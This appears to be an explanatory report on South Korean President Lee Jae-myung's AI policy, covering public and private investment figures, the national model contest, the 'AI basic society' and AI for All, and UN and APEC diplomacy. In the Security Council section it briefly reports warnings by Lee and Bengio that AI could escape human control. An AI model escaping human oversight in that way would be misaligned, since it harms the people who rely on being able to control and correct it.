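# Lee Jae-myung's AI Policy in South Korea: Public Investment, the "AI Basic Society" and the AI Basic Act

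## The 100 trillion won pledge and the investment that followed

Lee Jae-myung, a former human rights lawyer, mayor of Seongnam and governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, became President of South Korea after winning an early election on 3 June 2025. He had narrowly lost the 2022 election to the conservative Yoon Suk-yeol. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly when he was elected. The main opposition is Yoon's former party, the People Power Party.

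AI policy starts in the president's office, where Lee created the post of senior presidential secretary for AI. In June 2025 he gave it to Ha Jung-woo, until then head of AI research at Naver, the country's largest internet company. The Ministry of Science and ICT, whose minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister, buys the chips and runs most of the programmes. The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body that Lee chairs, coordinates policy across ministries.

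The 100 trillion won pledge is worth about $75 billion at an exchange rate of about 1,330 won to the dollar. That rate comes from The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), which converts 825 trillion won to $621.4 billion. The won has moved a good deal, so the dollar value depends on the rate used.

### What Lee pledged

On 14 April 2025, at his first official campaign event, Lee visited FuriosaAI, a Korean company that designs AI chips, and promised "an era of 100 trillion won" in AI investment. He also promised to secure at least 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models, and to develop a Korean ChatGPT that everyone could use for free. He aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China.

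Lee did not say who would pay for the pledge. The state's entire AI budget for 2025 was 3.6 trillion won, even after a supplementary bill had doubled it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025). Moon Jeong-hoon, a professor of industrial engineering at Yonsei University, told the paper that government research money could not reach 100 trillion won and that private and foreign capital would have to join. Lee's rivals pledged even more, with Han Dong-hoon, then running for the People Power Party's nomination, offering 200 trillion. Ha Jung-woo, who was still at Naver, thought it unrealistic to follow the United States and China and suggested Britain and France as the better comparison, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Candidates Pledge Hundreds of Trillions in Investment*.

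On 18 June 2025, two weeks after Lee took office, the science ministry described the 100 trillion won as combined investment by the government and the private sector. The ministry expected to contribute about a sixth of it. Its plan, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*, came to 16.08 trillion won over five years, including 12.3 trillion for reaching the top three by 2030. Other ministries also spend on AI, but most of the 100 trillion was always going to come from companies.

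### Sovereign AI and the contest to build a Korean model

A good part of the state's share goes to what Lee calls sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that a country controls itself rather than renting from foreign firms. He defended the idea on 20 June 2025 at the launch of an AI data centre in Ulsan, an industrial city in the south-east. Critics had asked why Korea should spend public money on a language model when ChatGPT already existed. Lee answered that this was like saying Korea shouldn't farm because Vietnam has plenty of rice, as Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025) reported. His point was that a country that gives up its own production because imports are cheap has nothing to fall back on when the seller raises the price or stops selling.

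The comparison with rice supports building a Korean language model as insurance, but it is a weaker argument that Koreans will use the model. Home-grown rice is about as good as imported rice, while a home-grown language model can be a generation behind. Kwak Gyu-tae, a professor at Soonchunhyang University, concluded in the Korea JoongAng Daily report that Korea should admit it is behind in the basic technology and become a fast follower.

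The government chose to build a national AI model anyway, through an elimination contest. The science ministry picked five teams in 2025. It gives them GPUs, tests their models periodically and drops the weakest, which leaves more GPUs for the rest. The target is a model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

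Naver's cloud company and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026, and a start-up, Motif Technologies, joined through an extra selection round. In August the ministry cut Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, the telephone company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The August test gave 40 points for benchmarks (standardised tests of a model's ability), 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' ratings. The outcome was awkward because Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and no other model from outside the United States and China ranked higher (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said Motif had fallen short on usability and applicability.

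Motif asked for the full scores on 27 August, nine days after the result, and the ministry published them the same day. SK Telecom scored 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8 (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). Motif came first on benchmarks but last with both experts and users. The weight given to experts and users is defensible, since a model that nobody adopts does little for the economy, but it fits poorly with the ministry's target, which was for raw performance.

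By September, Nam reported, ministry officials were reviewing whether to hold the final round at all. Bae had already described the evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards". He replied on Facebook that the contest would go on, since industry also needs cheaper and more specialised models, and that Korea should pursue frontier AI (models at the level of the world's best) at the same time. Han Dong-hoon, by now an independent lawmaker, did not accept the explanation that the field had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

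Ryu confirmed in October that the contest would continue, with a third evaluation in February 2027 that will leave two teams (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*). The government also wants a separate frontier project, funded by about 4.7 trillion won of state equity and a matching private sum. Ryu argued that handing out 1,000 GPUs at a time would never close the gap (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). By comparison, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry valued its GPU support for all three remaining teams at about 120 billion won over six months. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies and said the target should be the top Chinese models. He had not yet decided who would run the project or whether the contest's two winners would get preference.

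### Following the money

The announcements since June 2025 mix state budgets, policy funds and company pledges. Parliament approves the state budget one year at a time. A policy fund holds public money for later investment, often alongside private partners. Companies can delay or reduce the investments they pledge.

| Date | Announcement | State budget | Policy funds | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
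| August 2025 | Five-year agenda | 25 trillion won for AI, out of 210 trillion | – | – |
| October 2025 | Commitments around the APEC summit | – | – | Amazon: 7 trillion won. Nvidia: supply of 260,000 GPUs |
| November 2025 | 2026 budget proposal | 10.1 trillion won for AI | – | – |
| June 2026 | Three megaprojects | Not stated separately | – | 1,558 trillion won, public and private together |
| July 2026 | San Francisco package | – | – | $950 billion in business partnerships |
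| September 2026 | 2027 budget proposal | 21.3 trillion won for the megaprojects | Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won, for growth industries and regions; about 4.7 trillion won of equity for frontier AI | – |

Sources conflict on two of these figures. The total for the three megaprojects is reported as both 1,558 trillion won and about 4,700 trillion. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), the official account of the announcement on 29 June 2026, gives 1,558 trillion. The parts fit that total, with 800 trillion for four memory-chip plants in Honam, the south-western region around Gwangju, 550 trillion for AI data centres, and about 208 trillion left for everything else. Nothing in the announcement accounts for a further 3,000 trillion. Amazon's pledge of seven trillion won is about $5 billion, but one English translation mistakenly gives it as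 $50 billion.

The rows cannot be added into a grand total either. The San Francisco figure is the value a presidential official gave for deals between American companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and Korean ones such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, as reported in The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). Such a deal may be an order for memory chips, and the revenue would help pay for the plants in the June plan. Nvidia is selling the 260,000 GPUs, so that money leaves Korea.

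The state's own spending is easier to judge, and it has grown faster than Lee planned. In his first budget speech he proposed more than tripling AI spending, to 10.1 trillion won for 2026, according to China Daily's *South Korea's Lee puts AI center stage in first budget speech* (2025). For 2027 the science ministry alone asked for 9.42 trillion won, 57 percent of AI spending across the government, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). That implies about 16.5 trillion won for the whole government that year, slightly more than the five-year total the science ministry had planned in June 2025. The two budget proposals together come to almost 27 trillion won, compared with the 25 trillion that the August 2025 agenda set aside for Lee's full term. These totals may not be directly comparable, because the agenda may count only new projects, while the budgets count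 everything that includes AI.

The largest item in the science ministry's request is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs. Another 0.8 trillion won is for training data. These two items make up nearly all of the 4.7 trillion won figure that Ryu later gave for frontier AI, so adding that figure to them would count the same money twice.

The 21.3 trillion won for the megaprojects, up 97.2 percent on 2026, is mostly separate from the science ministry's AI request, which includes only 0.8 trillion won of it. The money covers semiconductors, physical AI (AI in robots, vehicles and factories) and AI data centres, along with power, water and industrial sites, according to Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*. Lee defended the proposal in parliament on 2 November, promising to "boldly invest in AI and future growth engines", according to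 The Korea Herald's *Lee vows bold investment in AI, future growth engines* (2026). The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. The approved research budget is 39.4 trillion won, with 4.0 trillion for AI, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

Lee never fixed the state's share of the 100 trillion won, which made the pledge hard to break. He has budgeted about a quarter of that amount in state money in two years. With company promises included, the total reached many times the pledged amount on the day he announced the megaprojects.

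### The top-three goal against the 2026 rankings

No single official measure defines the goal. *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"* (안, 2026) reported that Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, cited two rankings in November 2026, both of which place South Korea third. Stanford University's AI Index counts 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. Because this is a count, a country with eight middling models would rank above a country with one excellent model.

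Artificial Analysis compares each country's best model. The American model scored 63, the Chinese 60 and the Korean 47. Korea ranks third on this measure too, but it is 13 points behind China, which is only 3 points behind the United States. Treating the contest's 95 percent target as a ratio of these scores, which is a rough reading, puts Korea at about 75 percent. The ministry reported the same score of 47 for Motif's model in August, so the best evidence for Korea's third place probably comes from the team that the ministry had dropped.

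Neither ranking covers use, where sovereign AI does worse. About 91 percent of Koreans who used an AI app in October 2026 used ChatGPT, according to figures from the analytics service Mobile Index cited in the same article. ChatGPT had 18.8 million monthly users in the country, 44 percent more than a year before. Anthropic's Claude had climbed from seventh place to second. Eom described foreign apps' share of use as a problem still to solve, and the free public AI services that the government is preparing are partly meant to address it.

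### Objections and replies

Critics worried about financing from the start. In August 2025 the government said it could fund the whole 210 trillion won agenda without an extra fiscal burden, by cutting 116 trillion of other spending and raising 94 trillion in revenue. Experts called this plan unrealistic in The Korea Times' *Gov't AI initiative faces financing questions*. National debt had passed 1,300 trillion won, and one economics professor feared AI would lose funding to safety, demographic and regional spending if money ran short.

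A semiconductor boom then raised the government's expected revenue. Its 2027 budget proposal assumed 880.8 trillion won, more than 200 trillion above 2026. The government wanted to put 162.3 trillion into a new Future Fund for growth industries and regional development, while the People Power Party wanted to repay debt. Under their December compromise, the fund goes ahead, but the government may change only 20 percent of its spending without parliament's approval, down from the proposed 30 percent, and may use any surplus to redeem bonds. The parties also cut 6.4 trillion won from the fund's projects, according to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The money is available for now, but like the investment plans, it depends on chip demand, so a slump would hit tax revenue and company spending together.

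The charge of waste has more evidence. Lee wanted to support Korean-made NPUs, chips that run finished AI models at low power. But seven in ten Korean AI companies had no plans to adopt them in a 2024 survey by a state-affiliated institute, and Cho Hyungkeun of the software firm Moreh argued that the government should first pay for the software needed to make them usable. His comments are in Asia Business Daily's *[To the New President] 100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?*, where others in the industry said that useful services would be a better investment than another language model. The government plans to create demand by having the new data centres give priority to Korean chips and software. That may work, but it would tie the data centres to chips that most of the surveyed companies had no plans to use.

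More than half of the June 2026 total is for memory-chip plants, and two companies, Samsung and SK hynix, have promised all of that money. Lee said in August that he hoped the benefits would "not be limited to certain companies or regions". His choice of Honam, which he described as long left out of development, gives some support to the hope about regions. There is less evidence that the benefits will spread to other companies. Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance in the frontier project, but that project is small beside 800 trillion won. Some critics complained that the government was pressuring the companies to invest in the provinces. Lee answered that the government's job was to let companies "invest with better prospects and without suffering losses", through infrastructure and tax incentives (Moon, 2026, *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*).

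Power supply may be the hardest limit. The first phase of the data centres has a planned capacity of 8.4 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Lee conceded in the same speech that the existing chip sites at Yongin and Pyeongtaek, near Seoul, were close to their limits in power and water. He gave this as a reason to build in the south-west, which has water, land and renewable energy. The state power company, KEPCO, had nearly 29 trillion won in accumulated losses in 2025 and little room to issue more bonds, so someone else has to pay for part of the grid, or electricity prices have to rise. The climate and energy ministry's 2027 budget is up 15.8 percent, to 25.2 trillion won, partly to provide power and water for the megaprojects, according to *기후부, 새해 예산·기금 15.8% 증가한 25조 1986억원 확정* (주, 2026). Lee has also said that local governments will have to contribute, and that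 Gwangju and South Jeolla could offer 5 to 20 trillion won.

### What existed by late November 2026

The GPUs are the most tangible result. The government is to get 50,000 of Nvidia's 260,000. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group get 50,000 each, and Naver's cloud company gets 60,000. In *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, Nam (2026) reported that the government had secured computing capacity equal to about 21,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips by mid-November, and that Bae expected the rest by early 2027. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month. The science ministry met Nvidia the next day and said that the supply plan stood. A day later, Elon Musk claimed that many of Huang's deals had been handshakes without a written contract.

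Only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 GPUs that the government had allocated to 215 projects were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which relied on industry sources. Ryu said in November that the 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 supplementary budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). The two statements are two months apart, and Ryu may have meant that every GPU had been assigned to a user, not that all of them were running. Even so, the number of idle GPUs suggests that the GPU shortage Lee set out to solve in April 2025 was not the only thing holding Korean developers back.

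Private investors have also put in some money. On 6 November Nvidia paid 1.34 trillion won for 4.13 percent of Naver, as part of a joint data-centre business. The three remaining contest teams have working models, but the megaprojects, which account for most of the promised money, have barely progressed beyond planning. The government has chosen a military airport in Gwangju as the site for the chip plants, and in August Lee told officials to move the airport's functions elsewhere by 2028 (The Korea Times, *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects*, 2026).

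## The AI basic society: sharing access and profits

Lee wants the public to benefit from AI directly, as well as through jobs and exports. He calls this the "AI basic society" ("AI Universal Basic Society" in some official English texts of 2026), and he proposed a global version at the APEC summit. The idea is that the state should guarantee everyone access to AI and that everyone should get a share of the money it makes. The government has a service for providing access that is almost ready. Lee has made several suggestions for sharing the money but has not adopted any of them.

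### An older programme with AI added

Lee promoted a "basic society" well before he became president. In February 2023, as leader of the Democratic Party, he argued that welfare states rest on the assumption that people can live on their wages. He said technology now does most of the production, so wealth will concentrate among the few who own the technology. He wanted the state to guarantee everyone a basic life, starting with income, housing and finance, according to Oh in *Anchored Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Society'... Lee "The State Guarantees Fundamental Life"*.

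He made the same argument on Facebook on 22 May 2025, twelve days before the presidential election, this time about AI and robots. He promised to replace a "social safety net full of holes" with a "thick, seamless safety mat". Most of the pledges were ordinary welfare policy, such as child allowances, care and housing. AI appeared only briefly, near the end, as Asia Economy's *Lee Jae Myung Unveils Vision for Basic Society* shows.

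A week later, his campaign's policy booklet dropped the "basic" label, along with the basic income and basic finance proposals of his 2022 campaign. It promoted AI-led growth instead, but kept a pledge to guarantee "the basic lives of all citizens", according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae Myung Shifts Focus from "Basic" Series to AI* (2025). The omission may have been a response to the People Power Party, which was attacking the basic society as populism. The label returned after Lee took office. In July 2026, Bae, the science minister, told a government budget meeting that to become an AI power, Korea had to build an "AI basic society" as well as infrastructure (정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]'모두의 AI' 프로젝트 본격화…연내 무료 AI 챗봇 서비스 나온다*).

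### AI for All: who gets what, and who pays

Kim Yong-beom, Lee's chief of staff for policy, wrote on Facebook on 21 July 2026 that "access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right." He reasoned that AI will increasingly determine people's chances in education and work, so the state must ensure that nobody is shut out. He also distinguished access from welfare payments: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce." *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026) reported the post together with the science ministry's plans for AI for All, also translated as "AI for Everyone". The post does not create a legal right, but the project has rules, which the ministry explained the same day.

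Every citizen is to get a general chatbot, like ChatGPT, and a public-service agent. The chatbot is for questions, searches and writing. The agent finds benefits and services a person may qualify for, checks the conditions and files the application. Private companies run both. They must keep the essential functions free, even after the state's computing support runs out, and may not limit their use. They may carry advertising and sell advanced or specialised features.

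The ministry also regulates which models the companies use. Korean models that meet its standard for independent development must make up at least 50 percent, and each company must use other Korean companies' models for at least 30 percent. The companies may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones cannot handle well, such as difficult reasoning, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

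Six groups of companies applied, and on 28 August the ministry chose three. It gave 50 of 100 points for reaching users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry. This favoured companies that already had millions of customers. 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, compared the winners' plans:

| Lead company | How people will reach the service | Korean models |
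|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | App, phone calls and text messages | Mainly its own A.X K2 |
| Kakao | The messenger KakaoTalk, and phone calls through LG Uplus | Its own Kanana and LG's K-EXAONE |
| KT | Its own app, the web portal Daum and Genie TV | Several, including those of Upstage and Motif |

Motif's model can still count towards the Korean quota, because elimination from the national model contest does not disqualify a model.

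The state is providing 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for 2026. From 2027 it will also help with running costs, though it had not said by how much when it chose the companies. It has promised infrastructure support for five years (김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것"*). By the ministry's count, about 23 million Koreans already use generative AI, 21 million of them on the free versions of foreign services. If all 23 million switched, there would be one state GPU for every 45,000 users. The companies will therefore have to supply a lot of computing themselves, and they have no proven way to earn the money back.

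Bae told the Cabinet on 1 December that the service would open on the 15th. At that point, only people connected with the project were testing it. He expected the complete version at the end of 2027, according to *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026). The ministry plans to start adding personal assistants for managing money, learning and planning for retirement in 2027.

### Lee's doubts about a free service

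At the same Cabinet meeting, Lee said that a free service was "not very desirable" because people place little value on free things. He wanted users to pay without a real burden. They might pay and get the money back, possibly in local currency, which people can spend only in their own area. Or the state might give people coupons and let the companies compete for them. He said that a company that receives a fixed subsidy has no reason to work hard (최 (2026), in *李 "무료 반대"…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*).

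The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that Bae nevertheless repeated the next day that the service would be free. Two weeks before the launch, the president and his minister were describing the price differently. A full refund would technically reconcile the two descriptions, but people would still have to pay up front, which is hardest for those the project is supposed to reach. Coupons avoid this problem and also address Lee's complaint about subsidies, since a company would earn public money only by attracting users.

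The education ministry has its own access scheme, which will help universities buy paid AI subscriptions for their students from March 2027. It will receive about 20 billion won from the new Future Response Fund, probably the same as the Future Fund in the 2027 budget. Of 203 universities that answered a ministry survey in November, 146 already paid for some subscriptions, spending an average of 133 million won each, and 167 wanted to join (안 (2026), in *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입*). If all 167 joined, the state would contribute about 120 million won per university, and the universities would add their own money. The ministry hopes that buying together will lower the price of foreign AI services. It evidently doesn't expect AI for All to meet students' needs by March.

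### A Korean Nvidia with 30 percent in public hands

Lee made his best-known remark about sharing profits in March 2025, before the election was called. In a video discussion with AI experts, including Ha Jung-woo, he imagined a Korean company like Nvidia with 30 percent of its shares belonging to the people. He said Korea might then "not have to rely so much on taxes". A national fund or the state would invest in AI and hold the shares, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges..."*. In the same discussion he set the goal of free generative AI for all citizens, so the AI basic society included both access and profits from the start.

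A hypothetical example, not taken from any government plan, shows how much such a stake might bring in. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 trillion won. A 30 percent stake is then worth 300 trillion won, or about 5.8 million won ($4,300) for each of 52 million people. People cannot spend that value unless the fund sells shares. If the company instead pays out 1 percent of its value in dividends each year, the fund receives 3 trillion won, or about 58,000 won ($43) per person. That is less than half a percent of the 825 trillion won state budget for 2027. Paying everyone 100,000 won a month would cost 62.4 trillion won a year, more than a fifth of the stake's value.

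Nvidia's shareholders have made most of their money from the rising share price. The fund could also profit by selling shares as the price rises, but this would shrink the public stake. The fund would also have to buy in early, while the company was cheap. Because nobody knows which start-up will become the next Nvidia, it would have to back many companies and accept that most would fail. A public stake bought this way could be a good investment, but one successful company would not replace much tax revenue or pay for a basic income.

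### Excess profits and basic income

The question had become more practical by June 2026, because the semiconductor boom had given Korean companies enormous AI profits. At the press conference for his first anniversary in office, on 8 June, Lee said that "the fruits of growth must not remain confined to a select few corporations" and that his government would decide how best to use the extra tax revenue from semiconductors (*Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference*, 2026).

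He was more careful about excess profits. He said the government could not ignore the issue, but that it affected international trade and probably needed international discussion. He warned that companies might all leave if Korea acted alone. The news agency News1 also quoted him as saying that the subject would soon be on the agenda worldwide, and that until then Koreans should be very cautious even about debating it.

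Two days later The Economist published an interview in which Lee called for a new mechanism, such as basic income, to return part of the excess profits from AI to the public. His office quickly played this down, saying he was talking about a challenge the country might someday face in the move to an AI economy, not about any particular company or issue. The news site Pressian took the clarification as a denial that the government was about to start designing a basic income.

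These statements are compatible if Lee sees basic income as a long-term goal that Korea should pursue together with other countries. The goal would then have no date, because it would depend on an agreement that other governments have not made. Lee also did not say what counts as an excess profit. His words could refer to a tax on profits above some normal return, a special levy on chip makers or a dividend from a public fund, which would affect companies very differently.

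A smaller idea is closer to being tried. In July Bae suggested that people whose AI agents contribute something of value could earn credits for AI services (박 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현"…토큰·수익 환원 제안*). On 1 December Lee proposed a "data dividend" for people who use AI for All a lot, because their use helps improve it. The government is considering this along with vouchers, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). The dividend may attract users, but it would work more like a loyalty scheme than a basic income, because the heaviest users would get the most and people who don't use the service would get nothing. Some people would probably generate pointless traffic to collect the reward.

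### Objections and replies

The People Power Party called the basic society populism during the 2025 campaign. Kim Yong-tae, then its interim leader, asked who would repay the debt if not today's young people. According to Asia Economy's *"Populism" vs. "K-Nvidia Funding"... Debate Over Basic Society*, Lee replied that part of the profits from companies that grow with public funds can pay for welfare, so the state need not rely on taxes alone. This works only if the investments earn more than the state pays to borrow, and the money would take years to arrive. Kim Moon-soo, the party's presidential candidate, complained that he didn't understand what a basic society was. His complaint still seems fair, since the term has covered child allowances, housing, chatbots and shares in companies.

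Lee himself has raised the danger to investment. A levy on excess profits would fall mainly on Samsung and SK hynix, the companies his June 2026 investment plan depends on most. A public stake is safer in this respect, because the state takes nothing from existing owners if it buys new shares at a fair price. But the public then gets no share of the profits these companies already make, beyond ordinary taxes.

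There is also a good chance that people won't use the free service. Bae said in September that it would fail without a clear advantage over foreign AI (안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패" [현장]*). By December he put its performance at 90 percent of that of paid foreign services. The basis for that figure is unclear, and on the Artificial Analysis index Korea's best model reached only about 75 percent of the top American score. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, said in August that the Korean models were not yet good enough to compete directly. The public-service agent has a better chance than the chatbot because it will connect to government systems.

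That connection also makes mistakes more serious. At a parliamentary audit in October, Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party asked who would compensate an elderly person whom the service had misinformed about claiming the basic pension. He said people might expect the state to pay because it is a government project, but that parliament's research service had found that direct state compensation would be difficult. Bae answered that each service has an operator and promised to clarify how the partner companies would share responsibility (서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*).

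The most serious problem is that access does not provide an income. Kim Yong-beom replies that computing helps people produce. He is probably right about a shopkeeper who needs help with accounts or a student who can't afford a subscription. But Lee argued for a basic society on the grounds that wages will no longer support everyone once technology does most of the producing. If that happens, a free chatbot will help people do work that pays less and less, and they will still need money for rent and food. Access can make opportunity somewhat more equal, but by Lee's own reasoning people also need a share of the profits.

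### What is policy so far

AI for All and the student subscriptions are already policy. AI for All has operators, rules, GPUs and a launch date, although its price and long-term funding are unsettled. The 30 percent stake, the return of excess profits and basic income from AI remain aspirations, with no bill, tax rate or payment schedule. The state equity planned for frontier AI comes closest to a public stake, but state ownership does not by itself provide payments to citizens.

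When Ha became vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee in August 2026, he too said that the gains from AI must not go only to a few companies or groups. He said this while promising to deliver AI for All (안 (2026), in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*), so the practical measure was again access to AI.

The science ministry has promised an "AI Basic Society Plan for All" by the end of 2026. DigitalToday reported that about 40 officials and committee members discussed the plan at a workshop on 9 June, on topics including work, welfare, education and stronger social safety nets. As of 6 December, there was no sign that the ministry had published it.

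## What Lee tells the world about AI's risks and uses

Lee has promoted the AI basic society abroad as well as at home, but his strongest remarks to a foreign audience were about AI's dangers. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that AI could escape human control. He added that if AI ever brought humanity down, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common norms. His later speeches abroad have mostly been about access, growth and supply chains.

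### The Security Council debate

South Korea was an elected member of the Security Council in 2024 and 2025, and held its rotating monthly presidency in September 2025. It made an open debate on AI the main event of its presidency. The Council had held only two formal meetings on AI before, one initiated by Britain in 2023 and the other by the United States in 2024. South Korea's concept note asked how countries could reduce AI's risks to peace and use its benefits, and what role the Council should play, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

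On 23 September, in his *Address by His Excellency Lee Jae Myung* (2025) to the UN General Assembly, Lee warned of cyberattacks by "invisible enemies" and of a dystopia of inequality and human rights abuses if countries responded passively to AI. He thought countries that prepared for it could become more productive and strengthen direct democracy.

The next day, in a short statement before the debate, he compared AI with nuclear weapons. He said the United Nations' main concern at its founding had been how to manage the new nuclear threat, and that it was now time to "seek new governance" for AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Security Council Open Debate*. He proposed much less than the comparison suggests. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties and international inspections, but Lee did not call for an AI treaty, an inspectorate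 or a ban on any kind of AI.

Two scientists briefed the Council before Lee spoke. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. He said that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years if current trends continued. He also said that scientists did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions and do no harm. He was most worried about concentration of power, malicious use and loss of human control. His remedies were more specific than Lee's. He wanted international red lines, more safety research and technology that lets countries verify agreements, as they do with nuclear weapons.

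Yejin Choi, a Stanford University computer scientist who grew up in South Korea, spoke mainly about access. Only a few companies in a few countries can afford to build the most advanced models, and those models work worse in many languages other than English. She asked governments to fund research on smaller models that need less data and to build shared computing facilities for universities and poorer countries.

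Lee then recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had compared AI with a very cute tiger cub. Hinton uses the comparison to warn that the cub's owner should worry unless he can be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Lee said the cub "may well grow into a predator that devours us", but added that it might instead become a beloved companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. The quotation is from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

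He also compared AI to a knife, which is a tool for a chef and a weapon for a robber. Rules against misuse may be enough for a knife, which does nothing by itself, but a tiger acts on its own, and even a well-meaning owner can lose control of it. Lee's remark that AI "may soon be able to judge and decide for itself" fits the tiger comparison better. But he went on to call AI a tool that people must wield wisely, and his main remedy, a principle of responsible use, fits the knife comparison.

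Lee also warned that a wide technological gap could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain. If AI escaped human control, he expected a dystopia of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, and he thought an AI arms race could make the world less stable. He attributed the warning that AI might destroy humanity to "many experts". The UN transcript uses the word "downfall" here, while Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate* uses "extinction". Lee argued that the outcome depended on whether countries could agree on norms, and did not predict either one.

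Lee ruled out a Luddite attempt to reverse technological progress. He said countries should compete for their national interest and cooperate for the benefit of humankind. This fits his goal at home of making South Korea rank third in the world in AI. But he didn't explain what a country should do when the two aims conflict, for example when a safety test would delay its own model while a rival is about to release one.

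Lee also listed what South Korea had already done. The country and the Netherlands had drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, which affirms that international law applies to AI in war. In 2024 it had also hosted two summits, one on responsible military use of AI and one that produced the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, innovation and inclusion. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates these agreements to before Lee's presidency.

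The debate lasted three days and had 83 speakers, but the Council adopted nothing. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 2025* (2025) lists no outcome for any of the three sittings. But South Korea led three other resolutions to adoption that month, on Sudan, people missing in Iraq and Kuwait, and an international force against gangs, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025).

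A strong resolution on AI would have had little chance. The United States can veto any resolution, and its representative told the Council that the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. China, which also has a veto, urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance, while Russia had worried that the Council would pre-empt talks in other UN forums.

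### The APEC summit in Gyeongju

Five weeks later Lee hosted the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies. On 1 November he told them that South Korea would bring about a "Global AI Basic Society" in which all of humanity benefits equally from technology. He described the data centres, training and regulatory changes that would let global companies innovate freely in Korea, and proposed that APEC members use AI to cope with low birth rates and ageing. The only AI problem Lee raised, according to Seong's account in *President Lee* (2025), was the gap between economies.

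The leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for 2026 to 2030 that South Korea had proposed. APEC (2025) published the text. Members agreed to work towards three goals:

- helping their economies adopt AI;
- teaching AI skills to officials, businesses, workers and consumers;
- attracting investment in data centres, networks and power supply.

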